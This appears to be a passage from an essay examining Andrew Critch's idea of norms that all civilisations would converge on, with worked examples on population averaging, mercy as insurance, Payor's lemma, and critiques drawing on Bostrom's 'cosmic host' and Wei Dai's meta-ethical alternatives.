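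If Darwin's hive bees could reason, a worker would probably see nothing to steal inside her own hive, because she and her sisters store their honey in common. But honeybees rob other hives, and guards at the entrance try to keep robbers out, so she would probably understand stealing as something outsiders do. Wei Dai's civilisation might likewise form the idea of stealing as soon as it met another civilisation.

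Until then, though, its members would have no reason to ask the question, and here his objection is hard to answer. Even if Critch is right about what every civilisation would say in the game, the norm might play no part in how some of them live. Critch accepts that a norm can have effectively no followers, and gives the example of a rule that it is good to eat three grams of uranium with applesauce at a set time on Tuesdays. That is a reasonable way to use the word "norm", but anyone who wants to predict how other beings will behave needs norms that have followers.

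### Who belongs to the population

The cosmic answers also depend on who is in *G*. The commenter who raised the question of outsiders says that if Critch counts civilisations by the resources they control, he underweights bacteria and singletons (civilisations controlled by a single agent) that have consumed their own planets. People also risk filling *G* with beings much like themselves. Critch tries to avoid this by asking what any civilisation would need to function, rather than what particular aliens might like. Still, his longer list of cosmic answers includes mutual respect between humans and AIs and curiosity about shared morality, which sound rather like the values of the people he was writing for.

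He suggests a way to make the choice of population less arbitrary. Start with any broad distribution *D* of possible minds. Ask each mind in *D* which distribution it would choose, and average their answers to get a new distribution, *D*′. Then do the same with *D*′, and so on.

Suppose there are only two kinds of civilisation, traders and raiders. Traders think that 70% of all civilisations are traders, and raiders think that 40% are traders. If the starting distribution has a fraction *x* of traders, the next fraction is 0.7*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.9, it falls to 0.67 and then to 0.60. Starting from 0.1, it rises to 0.43 and then to 0.53. The fraction approaches 4/7, or about 0.57, from any starting value.

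Another commenter worried that minds which believe only in themselves would come to dominate the average. If raiders in the example think there are no traders, the next fraction is 0.7*x*, and a starting fraction of 0.9 shrinks to about 0.025 after ten rounds. Critch replied that civilisations do better when their members take account of each other. That is a reason to expect few such minds, but it doesn't fix the problem with the averaging. Even if traders thought that 99% of civilisations were traders, the fraction would shrink by 1% every round and approach zero. Critch could stop after a few rounds, but then the starting point would matter again.

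### Beings with nothing to offer

Norms that exist because they help beings cooperate may do little for those who have nothing to contribute. *Morality as coordination vs altruism* distinguishes harm to one's own group, harm to outsiders one might trade with, and harm to powerless people who can't trade or collaborate. It also argues that people can't devote much to doing right for its own sake until they have a solid basis of coordination. One commenter on Critch's essay was much more pessimistic and thought the cosmic Schelling answer would be that exploiting sentient beings who have no power is acceptable.

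Critch doubts this, though he is less confident here than about stealing. He thinks sentient beings would want a kind of insurance in case they became powerless themselves. Suppose mercy towards the weak uses 5 units of a civilisation's resources a year, and each year the civilisation has a 1% chance of falling into someone else's power and losing 1,000 units. If a general rule of mercy would prevent that loss, the rule is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units a year, so the civilisation should be willing to give up 5 for it.

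The insurance argument gives people a reason to support mercy only in situations they might face themselves. A civilisation might one day be weaker than its neighbours, so it has a reason to want mercy for conquered civilisations, but a human can't become a chicken, so the argument gives humans no reason to want mercy for chickens. The rule also protects the weak only if the powerful follow it, and Critch says he isn't at all confident about how widely they do.

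Another commenter expects norms to hold between beings whose power differs by a few orders of magnitude, but sees no compelling reason to extend them to grass. Critch answers that grass may have some value, even if very little. He may be right, but the argument from cooperation doesn't support this judgement about value, because nobody can make an agreement with grass.

### Agreement without contact

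Most members of *G* could never send each other a message. Critch's earlier essay *Acausal normalcy* considers how two beings could reach an agreement without any physical means of communication. One could simulate the other to see what it would do, but if both do this, every simulation contains another, without end. Critch thinks it is more efficient for each to write an argument or proof about the other, much as a schoolchild can use a formula to add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 instead of adding them one by one.

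He mentions a result called Payor's lemma, which avoids the endless nesting. Let *E* mean "both of us cooperate", and let □*E* mean "*E* is provable". Suppose each being follows this rule: cooperate if it is provable that □*E* → *E*, in other words, that if *E* is provable then *E* is true. The proof that both will cooperate is short:

1. If *E* is true, then "if □*E*, then *E*" is true as well. This is ordinary logic.
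2. So if *E* is provable, □*E* → *E* is also provable.
3. If □*E* → *E* is provable, both beings follow their rule and cooperate, so *E* is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together prove that □*E* → *E*.
5. Since □*E* → *E* is now provable, both beings cooperate.

This works only if each knows exactly which rule the other follows. Two computer programs that can read each other's code may meet this condition, but two civilisations that have never met do not. The proof also works whatever joint action *E* stands for. So beings who can't communicate could in principle reach an agreement, but the lemma doesn't help predict its terms.

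### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what humans might owe to other civilisations. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, gods, or the makers of a simulation that humans live in. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite.

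Norms could arise within the host in two main ways. Its members might converge on similar values as they develop, or they might keep different values but coordinate, either through contact or by predicting each other's choices. Even enemies can favour a common norm. For example, two countries at war may both wish that a powerful arbitrator would force them to stop fighting.

Bostrom says less than Critch about what the norms would be and more about why humans should respect them. One reason is prudence, since the cosmic host may be able to affect human interests. Another is the kind of consideration that a guest owes to the rules of a house. He also argues that if there are moral truths, beings who know far more than humans about nearly everything else may know more about morality too. He concludes that if humans build a superintelligence, they have reason to make it respect cosmic norms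 and not insist on human ones at all costs.

The argument from superior knowledge works only if the members of the host agree because they have understood something about morality. Suppose every powerful civilisation follows a rule against stealing because theft leads to destructive wars. Their agreement is good evidence that theft leads to such wars, but not that there is a moral truth about theft.

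*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique from 2026, sets out a ladder of assumptions in which each depends on the ones before it:

- Advanced civilisations are rational in some useful sense.
- At least some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
- They have stable preferences about the wider universe.
- Some of these preferences are morally binding on humans, or give humans a prudent reason to comply.
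- A superintelligent AI could discover what the preferences are.

If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about a third (0.8⁵). If each had a 60% chance, the chance for all five would be about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly moderate doubts compound. Also according to the critique, some civilisations might hide or take no interest in what happens elsewhere. If one civilisation could impose its rules on the others with almost no effort or loss, the result would, by the critique's standard, be domination rather than a norm.

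Critch's argument is safer than Bostrom's, mainly because it predicts less and so needs fewer of these assumptions. He asks only what beings would say in an imagined game, so they don't have to coordinate in reality or care what humans do, and their answers don't have to bind anyone. They still have to be rational enough to reason about each other's reasoning.

### Shared values and shared terms

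Bostrom's distinction between having similar values and coordinating despite different ones also matters for Wei Dai's "Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives", a forum post from 2014. The possibilities it lists are roughly these:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most advanced beings discover them and come to have similar values.
2. There are such facts, and most beings find them motivating, but they also keep some values of their own.
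3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn a being's drives and feelings into coherent preferences.
4. There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection would lead to one settled set of values for that person.
5. Even one person's reflection could end in different places, depending for instance on the order in which they met the arguments.
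6. There are no facts about what is rational either.

A commenter on Critch's essay notes that Wei Dai says he is discussing what beings should value, not how they cooperate and compromise. A grand bargain in which most beings merged their preferences therefore wouldn't be an example of the first possibility. Beings could agree not to steal from each other in nearly all of the six cases. Ruth and Omar could agree to this even if the weight Omar gives foreigners depended on which books he happened to read first. The sixth case is harder, because predictions about bargains usually assume there is some fact about which choices serve a being's ends.

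The same commenter doubts that anyone could tell shared values apart from a successful bargain, since the two would look alike while the bargain lasted. One test is what happens when one side no longer needs the other. A being that thinks stealing is bad will still leave a helpless neighbour's goods alone, while one that was only keeping an agreement may take them. Rawls similarly distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. The test would fail if both sides had changed their own values to seal the bargain, but they would then share those values.

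Some agreements also require more common ground than others. Beings with no goals in common can still agree to keep out of each other's way, but they can't pool their resources for something they all value. Forethought accepts that this kind of cooperation is impossible if people's values diverge entirely.

### What human disagreement implies for other minds

It would be evidence against all advanced civilisations sharing first principles if Ruth and Omar would never agree on them, however long they reflected. If reflection can't lead two members of one species to give foreigners' interests the same weight, it probably won't lead a human and a rational bee to agree about killing one's brothers.

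Discovering that all humans agree on reflection would be less informative than discovering that they don't. Their common evolution might explain the agreement, and beings with a different history might agree among themselves on something else.

A permanent disagreement between Ruth and Omar would weaken Critch's prediction about stealing much less, because his argument requires only that beings have plans that others can spoil, not that they share first principles. Wei Dai's objection even suggests that disagreement makes a norm against stealing more likely, since a civilisation whose members all wanted the same thing might have no use for one. The human evidence fits this, although it comes from only one species. Curry and colleagues found that societies nearly always approve of returning favours and respecting property, yet philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics still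 disagree about those foundations.

Disagreement could still undermine norms of cooperation if some beings' first principles forbid cooperation, as with a community that thinks God will punish it for tolerating a false festival. Critch would probably say that such communities don't grow very large because they waste so much on fighting, but it is hard to be sure, since some of the largest human empires grew by conquest.

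### Predicting what beings do and what they say

Experiments on confabulation suggest that people often give reasons that didn't produce their actions. If other beings do the same, their stated principles are a poor guide to their behaviour. What helped their ancestors survive, and what they now stand to gain or lose, would be better guides. To predict whether a civilisation would rob visitors, we should first find out whether it expects to meet them again and whether the visitors could retaliate, and then read its philosophers.

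Incentives usually leave several possibilities open, however. By the folk theorem, patient beings can sustain almost any arrangement that each prefers to conflict. Suppose two civilisations have to divide 100 asteroids, and each would accept any share above 20 rather than fight. Splits of 50–50 and 25–75 would both be stable. If they can't negotiate, they need a split that stands out to both.

The result of dividing equally, which seems the obvious choice, depends on what is counted. If one civilisation has one trillion members and another has three trillion, equal shares for each civilisation give them 50% each, while equal shares for each member give them 25% and 75%. Bostrom mentions a similar problem about how much say each civilisation should have in cosmic norms. The options include one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of free energy, and he warns humans not to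 insist on whichever seems fairest to them.

A focal point needs a reason that others can recognise, even if that reason doesn't explain how anyone normally behaves. A researcher who knew that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the stockings on the far right could have predicted their choices fairly well. But if two shoppers had wanted to pick the same pair without talking, they couldn't have relied on a bias neither knew about. They would have looked for something obvious to both, and might have settled on the first pair from the left.

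In the communities that Critch remembers, by contrast, everybody could name the norm against premarital sex, so they would have given the same answers on a survey, but the norm predicted their behavior poorly.

Predicting what other minds do may require different evidence from predicting what they say when they try to agree. A rational bee might leave the next hive's honey alone because the guards would kill her, but sincerely explain that she does so because robbery destroys trust. She would be wrong about her motive, but a visitor from another planet could probably have predicted her explanation.
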